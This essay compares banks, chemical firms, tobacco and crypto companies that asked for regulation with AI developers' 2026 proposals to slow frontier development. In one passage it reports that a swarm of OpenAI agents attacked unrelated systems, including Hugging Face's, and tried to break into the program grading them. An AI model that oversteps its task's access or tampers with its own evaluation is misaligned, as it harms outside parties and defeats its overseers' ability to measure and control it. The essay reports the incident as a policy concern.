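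Citibank held slightly less than half of Citigroup's assets in 2006, and the OCC had limited power to examine the rest. The group's investment bank, which answered to the SEC and the Federal Reserve, bought mortgages and mortgage bonds and repackaged them into new bonds. It placed the new bonds in separate vehicles, which raised money by selling short-term debt. Citibank then gave the vehicles "liquidity puts", promises to fund them if investors stopped renewing the debt.

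The OCC regarded the puts as low-risk. The bonds had the highest ratings, and Citibank had long made similar promises to other vehicles. The first deals contained good mortgages, but in the mid-2000s the investment bank started using riskier subprime loans. The examiners had no direct knowledge of the loans, because another company in the group had packaged them. When investors stopped renewing the debt in 2007, Citibank took on $25 billion of the bonds, more than half of the $43 billion that Prince said he had not known about until September.

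The OCC's limited reach is a fair excuse for not knowing what was in the loans. It is a weaker excuse for misjudging the puts, because Citibank itself had made those promises. It does not apply to the bank's London branch, which the OCC supervised and which took on similar risks through derivatives. Examiners reviewed the London business early in 2007, but the exposures Citigroup reported late that year were much larger than those in the risk reports the examiners had seen.

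Takeover lending was growing quickly too. In 2006 Citigroup's managers raised their limit on loans waiting to be sold to other lenders from $35 billion to $50 billion, and six months later they doubled it to $100 billion. Citigroup made most of these loans through a company that the Federal Reserve supervised. When Prince asked officials in June 2007 to restrain the banks, Citigroup had just nearly tripled this limit under him, and those officials already had authority over the business.

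The examiners' sharpest criticism came after the losses. On 14 February 2008 the agency sent Citigroup a confidential letter, OCC (2008), based partly on a review of how the group had handled three years of earlier warnings. The Columbia Journalism Review (2011) quotes the letter's findings that risk management had "insufficient authority" and that the board had "no effective oversight role". In its annual report eight days later, Citigroup assured shareholders, who could not see the letter, that its financial controls were sound.

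In May 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York made Citigroup draw up a plan for monitoring its risks better, according to the Huffington Post. By November, officials expected Citibank to run out of money within a week without substantial government help.

Citigroup's national banks, which the OCC supervised, lost $6.3 billion in 2008, while the rest of the group lost about $21.4 billion. This is some evidence that close supervision helped, but the rest of the group held much of the riskier business to begin with, and the OCC's examiners were not responsible for that.

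### The New York Fed's diagnosis

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim to find out what its staff should learn from the crisis. Beim was a former investment banker who taught at Columbia Business School. Dudley told him to be completely candid, and Beim spent the summer working with eight of the Fed's senior vice-presidents. Their report remained confidential until the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission obtained a copy and posted it online.

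Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014) describes the 27-page report, which found that examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted a superior, and that layers of review watered down their findings. Many staff thought supervisors had been slow to look for problems or insist on a remedy because of "excessive deference to banks", which one supervisor called regulatory capture.

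David Beim told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory capture has a strong form and a weak form (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). In the strong form, which George Stigler described, an industry gets a rule that it wants. In the weak form, the rule goes against the industry but the regulator does not enforce it firmly. Beim had found a great deal of the weak form at the New York Fed but no evidence that the Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

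Beim blamed ordinary ambition for some of this. An examiner who wanted promotion did better by agreeing with colleagues, and he believed that every bright mid-career regulator had some hope of a better-paid job at a bank. He recommended a three-year ban on such moves.

Examiners also depended on the banks to explain their business. Beim had seen this as a banker. In 1979 he began building a business at Bankers Trust in swaps, a new kind of derivative, and about a year later the New York Fed asked whether a team could visit to learn what swaps were. He spent several hours explaining, but the visitors still understood much less than the bankers who worked with swaps every day. A regulator can demand data, but a banker is more likely to explain it to someone he gets on with. The same could be true of embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with employee-like access inside AI companies.

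Beim's account is credible because the people he worked with were describing their own institution. But it does not measure how often deference changed a decision, and his point about future jobs is an inference about people's unspoken thoughts. It also cannot explain all the failures at Citigroup, where the OCC had sent the larger team and neither agency could easily see the whole group.

A later dispute suggested that the culture had been slow to change. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings before the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. In the recordings, which journalists published in September 2014, her superior Mike Silva tells colleagues that he will press Goldman hard. Beim described Silva as very timid when the time came to do so. Silva had been one of the eight officials who worked on the 2009 report, and he left for the finance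 company GE Capital in 2013. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to soften her findings. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The recordings are better evidence of how the meetings went than of why she lost her job.

### Guidance on risky mortgages

The mortgage insurers who had campaigned for stricter guidance got much of what they wanted in October 2006, but not the specific penalties they had asked for. Regulators could not punish a bank simply for departing from guidance, but examiners could criticise it, and regulators could order it to stop any practice that threatened its safety. Most banks prefer not to risk finding out what an examiner will do, so guidance often has more effect than its legal status suggests.

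The regulators were also late. They took ten months to turn their December 2005 draft on option ARMs and interest-only loans into final guidance, and by then house prices had been falling for about six months. Their statement on 2/28 loans came in June 2007, after New Century had gone bankrupt.

Citibank's experience shows the effect of the delay. In October 2006 Citigroup moved about $200 billion of assets into the bank from other parts of the group, and roughly a tenth were subprime mortgages. The OCC found these mortgages substantially worse than it had expected. Other Citigroup companies had made the 2005 loans and most of the 2006 ones before the new guidance took effect. Citibank made only a limited number of subprime loans under that guidance in 2007, but it took heavy losses on its mortgages from all three years.

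The federal guidance did not cover independent lenders. State regulators published a parallel version for them in November 2006, but each state had to adopt it separately. Mortgage buyers could also put pressure on lenders. In February 2007 Freddie Mac announced that it would stop buying bonds backed by 2/28 loans unless the lender had checked that the borrower could afford the full rate. The change was due to take effect in September, by which time most of the market had disappeared.

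Nobody can say with much confidence how well the guidance worked, because investors stopped buying subprime loans at about the same time. Its main test, whether the borrower could afford the full rate, was sensible, and a lender applying it would have had trouble justifying the loan in the Federal Reserve's worked example. A binding version for all lenders in 2004 would probably have prevented many defaults, and the Federal Reserve already had the power to write one.

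### Leveraged lending after 2013

In March 2013 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued guidance on leveraged loans that was much like the instruction Prince had wanted. It said that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) "raises concerns" in most industries. A borrower also had to be able to repay all its senior secured debt, or half its total debt, within five to seven years.

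Suppose a private equity firm wants to buy a company that earns $100 million a year. Debt of $550 million would be less than six times the company's earnings, but $700 million would be above that mark, and a bank that arranged the larger loan could expect questions from its examiners. In 2007 a cautious bank had to assume that a rival would lend the $700 million instead, but now all the large banks faced the same questions.

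In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, New York Fed economists Kim, Plosser and Santos (2017) compared lending by the largest and most closely supervised banks with lending by other banks and by nonbanks, which the guidance did not cover. The largest banks reduced their lending only after November 2014, when regulators explained in more detail what they expected under the guidance they had issued 20 months earlier.

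Much of the business then moved to nonbanks, which were exempt, like the third lender in the restraint game. The banks lost the fees, and private equity firms could still get their loans.

Some of the risk returned to the banks indirectly. Kim, Plosser and Santos found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. If an investment fund makes a $100 million takeover loan with $40 million of its own money and $60 million from a bank, the fund absorbs the first $40 million of losses. If the company fails and the fund recovers only $50 million, the bank loses $10 million. The bank is safer than if it had made the whole loan itself, but it can still lose money on a loan that its examiners might have discouraged it from making, and it knows less about the borrower.

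Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that the nonbanks lent on looser terms than the banks had. So the shift to nonbanks did not necessarily make the loans worse, and investors in a fund can usually bear losses with less damage to the economy than a bank's depositors can. Kim, Plosser and Santos conclude that the guidance reduced the banks' leveraged lending, but that it is less clear whether it made the financial system safer.

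The guidance's legal basis was also weak. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the guidance counted as a rule, which the regulators should have submitted to Congress. The regulators soon began stressing that it was not binding. In December 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew it, partly on the grounds that it had pushed lending out of the regulated banks.

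Prince had asked regulators to direct "us" to tighten up. In 2007 "us" could reasonably mean the big banks, since they arranged most of the large takeover loans. A few years later, a rule for banks alone no longer covered everyone who could arrange them. A sincere request for restraint can therefore fail even when regulators grant it in full, because firms other than those that asked can make the same product.

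### Clearing the derivatives backlog

The most successful of the five episodes concerned a backlog of paperwork for credit default swaps. In these contracts, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. Dealers at the large banks agreed trades by phone or electronic message, then exchanged signed confirmations of the terms. Trading grew so fast that the confirmations fell far behind. By September 2005, the 14 largest dealers had more than 150,000 unconfirmed trades, most of them over 30 days old, according to a 2007 review by the Government Accountability Office.

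A dealer with an unconfirmed trade might discover a disagreement about the terms only when the borrower defaulted. Hedge funds also passed their side of trades to someone else without first getting the original dealer's consent, so the dealer could be wrong about who owed it money.

That month the New York Fed, under its president Timothy Geithner, called in the 14 dealers along with their other supervisors from the United States and Europe. In October the dealers promised in writing to cut the number of confirmations more than 30 days late by 30% by the end of January 2006. They met that target and accepted a harder one, a 70% cut by the end of June. They also agreed to stop accepting transferred trades without prior consent and to move more of the work onto a shared electronic system. By September 2006, confirmations more than 30 days late had fallen by 85%, and the total backlog by 70%.

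Nobody had passed a law, so this looks like a counterexample to Cox's verdict on voluntary regulation. Several conditions made it easier than restraining mortgage or takeover lending:

- **The target was a number with a date.** The dealers reported their backlogs to the supervisors regularly, and anyone could tell whether they had kept their promise. The SEC's staff had no comparable target for reducing Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings.
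- **Almost every important dealer took part.** A hedge fund that disliked the new rule on transfers could not easily take its business elsewhere. A single dealer that insisted on consent might have lost customers, but 14 acting together did not.
- **The dealers wanted the result.** Late confirmations exposed them to losses and disputes. Clearing them cost money for staff and technology, but did not require the dealers to give up profitable trades.
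- **The supervisors acted together and had other powers.** They could not regulate the credit derivatives market directly, but each dealer had to deal with at least one of them on many other matters.

The supervisors' invitation also got around the antitrust problem Prince had described, because the dealers could agree openly, at the regulators' request, on how to process trades. It helped that an agreement about paperwork does not fix the price or terms a customer gets.

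The second and third conditions probably mattered most. Each dealer gained from orderly records if the others also kept them, and no large outsider could profit by refusing. But any bank that held back on takeover loans gave up fees that nonbanks were ready to collect.

When trading surged in the summer of 2007, the backlog temporarily grew again, and the dealers had to make further commitments. Their promises also did not limit how many swaps anyone could sell. Cox told the Senate Banking Committee in September 2008 that the market had reached a face value of $58 trillion, twice its size in 2006, and that no regulator had authority over it. A week earlier, the Federal Reserve had rescued the insurer AIG, which had sold credit default swaps on mortgage bonds and could not find the collateral its customers demanded.

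## How have similar requests turned out in other industries?

Among the banking episodes, only the clean-up of derivatives paperwork clearly succeeded. Results varied more in other industries. DuPont asked for limits on one of its chemicals and within two years decided to stop making it. Philip Morris got the regulator it had asked for and kept selling cigarettes. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX lobbied for a law against what he was doing. American chemical companies wrote their own code of conduct, and researchers have since measured whether it worked.

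### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronic parts and blew insulating foam. DuPont sold them as Freon and in the mid-1970s owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont argued against restrictions while promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

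Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain why DuPont later changed sides. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, but European governments did not follow. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market and were left with more factories than they needed. For over a decade, prices did not rise in real terms. DuPont had found possible substitutes, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were still available, and in the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding research on them.

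British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. In a statement dated 26 September 1986, DuPont supported a United Nations protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and said producers could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years, given "the necessary incentives".

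In practice the incentive had to be a law, because the substitutes would cost 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs. If a refrigerator sold for $600 and contained $2 worth of CFCs (both prices are invented), a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3%. A manufacturer that paid this alone would get nothing in return, but the industry could easily bear it if every firm had to pay. The chemical companies would also replace a cheap commodity with specialised products that few competitors could make, whereas a bank that tightened its takeover loans had no such replacement to sell.

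But DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to end CFC production, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and environmental groups wanted it to end within ten. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was no immediate crisis that "demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a critical history by Greenpeace. Its objection to a purely American rule was reasonable, given what had happened after the aerosol restrictions. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol partly because American officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage. The treaty, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

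DuPont was still making CFCs in March 1988, when its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within a week DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs entirely.

A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. This may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already made its commercial choice in 1986. DuPont's head of external affairs had also warned colleagues that another producer might announce its withdrawal first and take the credit. By then, both profit and scientific evidence favored withdrawal, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decision.

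Governments soon went further, agreeing in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. The United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995, after DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up. The large chemical companies gained most commercially. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost out because they could not make the substitutes.

But DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though much less. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* described the refrigerator industry as "pinning its hopes on Du Pont" for a new coolant. Electronics companies, however, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning instead of waiting, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its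 remaining CFC business.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco regulator

In the 1990s Philip Morris, the leading American cigarette maker, joined other tobacco companies in suing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop it from regulating their products. They won in 2000, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that power. Yet Philip Morris later supported a law that would grant it. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014), a law review article, argues that this helped the company and harmed the agency.

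The company first announced that it would support some federal regulation, but it gave no specifics. Five public health groups responded by challenging it to back the FDA provisions of a 1998 Senate bill, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Public Health Groups Call on Philip…*. Based on *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, an account on the advocacy site SourceWatch, the company seems to have wanted the FDA to inform adults about the risks of smoking and stop manufacturers from adding new risks. Under that arrangement, only Congress could order manufacturers to remove harmful substances that occur naturally in tobacco.

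Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied internal Philip Morris documents that had become public mostly through lawsuits. According to a summary by their university, UCSF (2005), the company changed its position on regulation as part of a wider effort to present itself as socially responsible. It worked closely with legislators and ran polls that made the public appear to agree with it by offering a choice between two extremes. McDaniel and Malone concluded that the company's bad image had been hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The documents are stronger evidence of motive than outsiders usually get, because the company did not write them for publication.

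President Barack Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. It gave the FDA authority over tobacco products, restricted advertising and promotion, and required larger health warnings. It also barred companies from suggesting that FDA regulation made a cigarette less harmful, which removed one advantage Philip Morris might have hoped for. But it left the power to ban cigarettes with Congress.

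The company's competitors opposed the act and complained that it would help the market leader strengthen its position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Their complaint is a version of the "raising rivals' costs" argument. A small brand needs advertising to win customers from a famous one, so limits on advertising tend to preserve existing market shares. The complaint is plausible, though the competitors would probably have disliked strict regulation even if it had hurt everyone equally.

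Philip Morris obtained binding limits on itself without giving up its main product, and those limits may have made that product's position more secure. Some of them were still worth having for public health. The terms Congress set in the bill mattered more than whether Philip Morris meant what it said about responsibility.

### FTX and the crypto bill

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own account. In February 2022 he told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could protect investors better by taking a larger role (SIFMA, *Senate Ag Committee Digital Asset Hearing*). That year he became the main promoter of the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. The head of one crypto trade association called him and FTX "the driving force" behind it (Schwartz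 2022, *SBF is about to be grilled by Congress*). Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, met him ten times about a separate application by FTX.

The bill would have required exchanges to register with the CFTC, keep records for at least five years and appoint a chief compliance officer. It would also have prohibited exchanges from mixing customers' money with their own, and from investing customers' money in anything except US Treasury bonds or similarly safe assets (CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022)).

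Bankman-Fried was already doing what the bill would have prohibited. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he took more than $8 billion of customers' money from 2019 to 2022. He had associates change FTX's software so that Alameda could withdraw almost unlimited amounts, while he told customers that the exchange kept their deposits separate and safe. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

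FTX is the clearest case of a financial firm whose call for regulation was no evidence of safe conduct. It would have done well on most of the checks an outsider can make. Bankman-Fried supported a bill with specific terms, the bill would have covered American exchanges including his own, and his lobbying matched his public position. He also seemed to be spending his own money on politics. CoinDesk counted $5.2 million for Joe Biden's presidential campaign and another $40 million before the 2022 elections. But prosecutors found that he had made millions of dollars of political donations with customers' money.

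An independent count of customers' deposits would have been a much better signal, because an honest exchange could have arranged one at modest cost and FTX could not have passed it. The donations bought access instead. Fortune (2024) reported that at the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had meant to act altruistically and said Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence.

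He may have had a commercial motive too. Critics said the bill would have been almost impossible for decentralised exchanges to obey. These exchanges, which competed with FTX, run on software without a company holding customers' money. The sponsors seem to have taken the objection seriously, because a leaked draft exempted people who only wrote or published software.

After the collapse, Behnam told senators that the bill could in theory have kept FTX and Alameda in check (Blockworks' *SBF-Backed Crypto Bill Could Have Prevented FTX Catastrophe, CFTC Chair Says*). The bill would have given his own agency more powers and money. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was competing with the CFTC for authority over crypto, called the bill "too light-touch". Bankman-Fried was willing to lie to customers, lenders and investors, and would presumably have lied to a regulator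 too. The bill would have helped only if examiners had checked where the money was, including money held by companies outside the United States.

His campaign led to no binding limits. By December 2022 the bill had lost almost all chance of passing that year, partly because of its association with him. A dishonest advocate can hurt the chances of a rule that might have been useful.

### The chemical industry's own code

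In the 1980s a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a program called Responsible Care, which was closer to pre-emptive self-regulation than to a call for regulation. Part of the companies' aim was to avoid stricter laws, and they kept making their usual products.

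From 1989 every member of the association had to adopt the program, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required steps such as setting up a process for reducing waste, but set no targets for how much pollution to cut. Companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked.

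The study used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for a facility of its size in its branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members. They were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

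Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join the program. King and Lenox found that members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar facilities. Emissions fell faster across the industry after the program began, but most of the change came from non-members. Adjusted for size and other differences, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2.

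These results do not prove that joining made a company perform worse. Members may have faced harder problems from the start, or reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time. In that test, members' slower improvement relative to similar facilities was no longer statistically significant, but members and nonmembers still differed in how much their improvement had sped up. The result for relative improvement depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the program did not make members cut emissions faster.

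In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join the program. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. An early version of the study found no average reduction in pollution per unit of output, and an increase of 7% to 9% on some measures. The final version put the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at about 16%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method, but neither version found the reduction the program was meant to bring.

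The record on accidents was better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. With a second method, the figure was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A company has strong reasons to prevent explosions and leaks at its own plants, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. That could explain why a program without penalties might reduce accidents but not pollution.

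Members also benefited in ways that did not depend on their emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one company did less harm to other chemical companies after the program began. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) reports that government safety inspectors made fewer planned visits to members, and possibly gentler ones. Fewer visits may have been sensible if members had fewer accidents, but they are harder to justify if inspectors relied on membership alone.

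In 2005 the association began requiring members to hire accredited outside auditors and complete a first audit by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors checked whether a company had systems for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

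The audits seem to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small effect. An auditor who checks only a company's procedures can honestly certify one that pollutes as much as before.

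The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) lists a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, while the number of facilities reporting such pollutants rose by 14%. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures cannot show what the Responsible Care program achieved.

Binding rules came from government. In 1988, laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original program, and by 2002 they covered 75%. The program did not prevent regulation, though nobody can tell whether it delayed any.

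### Four conditions for success

Comparing these four cases can suggest what makes a request more likely to lead to effective limits, but it can't show how often such requests succeed. This section includes them because their outcomes differed, and another four might all have ended like FTX. Requests that governments ignored also leave less for historians to study.

| Case | Substitute product | Few producers | Measurable compliance | Government ready to act |
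|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Yes, at a higher price | Yes | Yes: tonnes produced | Yes |
| Philip Morris | None it wanted to sell instead of cigarettes | Yes | Partly: advertising and labels, more easily than harm | Yes, by 2009 |
| FTX | Yes: an exchange that left deposits alone | No | Yes, but nobody outside checked | No: agencies and committees disagreed |
| Responsible Care | For some chemicals and processes | No | Yes for emissions, but the codes set no level | Partly, through separate laws |

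DuPont's case was the only one that met all four conditions, and the only one in which the dangerous product largely disappeared. DuPont had a substitute, so it stood to gain from a ban. A treaty could cover most of the market because there were fewer than six major producers. The industry already had a reliable system for reporting its production. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, which helped prompt its request for regulation.

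The conditions can also conflict with other aims. A few producers are easier to supervise than many, but they can charge more once a rule keeps others out. A substitute may bring new dangers, as with some of DuPont's replacements, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

The history of American nuclear power suggests that a substitute is not always necessary. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspected its own plants. There were few power companies, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Like the derivatives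 dealers, the power companies had promised something that others could check, and they knew that a regulator could step in.

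## What are AI developers asking governments to do while they keep building?

Charles Prince asked officials to restrain his industry once, at a private dinner, while the heads of the leading AI companies ask publicly every few months. Anthropic's requests have become much stricter. In 2025 it asked for published safety tests, and in November 2026 it asked for a legal power to stop a model's training.

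### From Senate testimony to a staff petition

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. In July Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the same subcommittee for a system of testing and auditing, but Congress created neither the agency nor the system.

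For a while, Anthropic asked only that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every company and country took part. Amodei also wanted more time, but said an enforceable agreement with rivals abroad would be hard to reach. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. He thought that would leave a race between companies such as his and Hassabis's, and that the two of them could reach an agreement.

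In June Anthropic proposed a way for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to pause together. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic cited measurements showing that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours, doubling roughly every four months.

In his June essay, Amodei asked for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power, an outside body would test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further. But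 his proposal covered only the release of models, so a company could have kept training and using a dangerous one internally.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. The signatories were therefore asking for the means to slow down later, so someone who opposed an immediate slowdown could have signed. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that one of the main objections was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work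 that companies could stop themselves.

### The plan of 12 September

By 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei was calling for the slowdown itself: "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and capabilities had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

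Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside safety assessors employee-like access, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
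- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depended on other companies and on governments.

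Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Hassabis, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the other supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies use, had disagreed two days earlier. On 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

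### The statements of 30 November

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the principles in detail, along with the measures Anthropic had already taken.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Obeys state laws that already require published safety frameworks and test summaries |
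| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | Has let American and British government institutes test models before release, by voluntary agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier developer | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
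| Pacing | No training or use of models above set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Waits for a law, but has delayed its own next model |

During the 14 days, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. Suppose, for illustration, that each model takes 90 days to build and developers need the previous model to build it. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by 16%, to 104 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. Researchers could still work with older models in the meantime, so the real slowdown would be smaller. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

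Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

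These measures appear costly, since engineers who work on security are not making the next model more capable. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or taken it as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. One day's share price can't show which explanation is right, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders were making a sacrifice.

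A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. In an accompanying statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

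Amodei is much clearer than Altman and Brockman about what he wants from Congress. As Parekh points out, OpenAI's statement doesn't specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. A legislator could turn Amodei's principles into a bill, but before doing the same with OpenAI's statement would have to ask the company who should set its limits and how to measure them.

### Competitors at home and in China

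The companies most often say they continue because stopping alone would do no good. If Anthropic stopped, its customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and less careful companies might build the most capable models. That is a good reason not to stop alone, and the two banks in the restraint game had the same reason.

The argument about rivals doesn't explain why a developer must go at full speed until there is a rule. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase a good part of any lead Anthropic had. Anthropic delayed its model anyway. A company can evidently exercise some restraint before a law exists, though the argument about rivals cannot establish how much.

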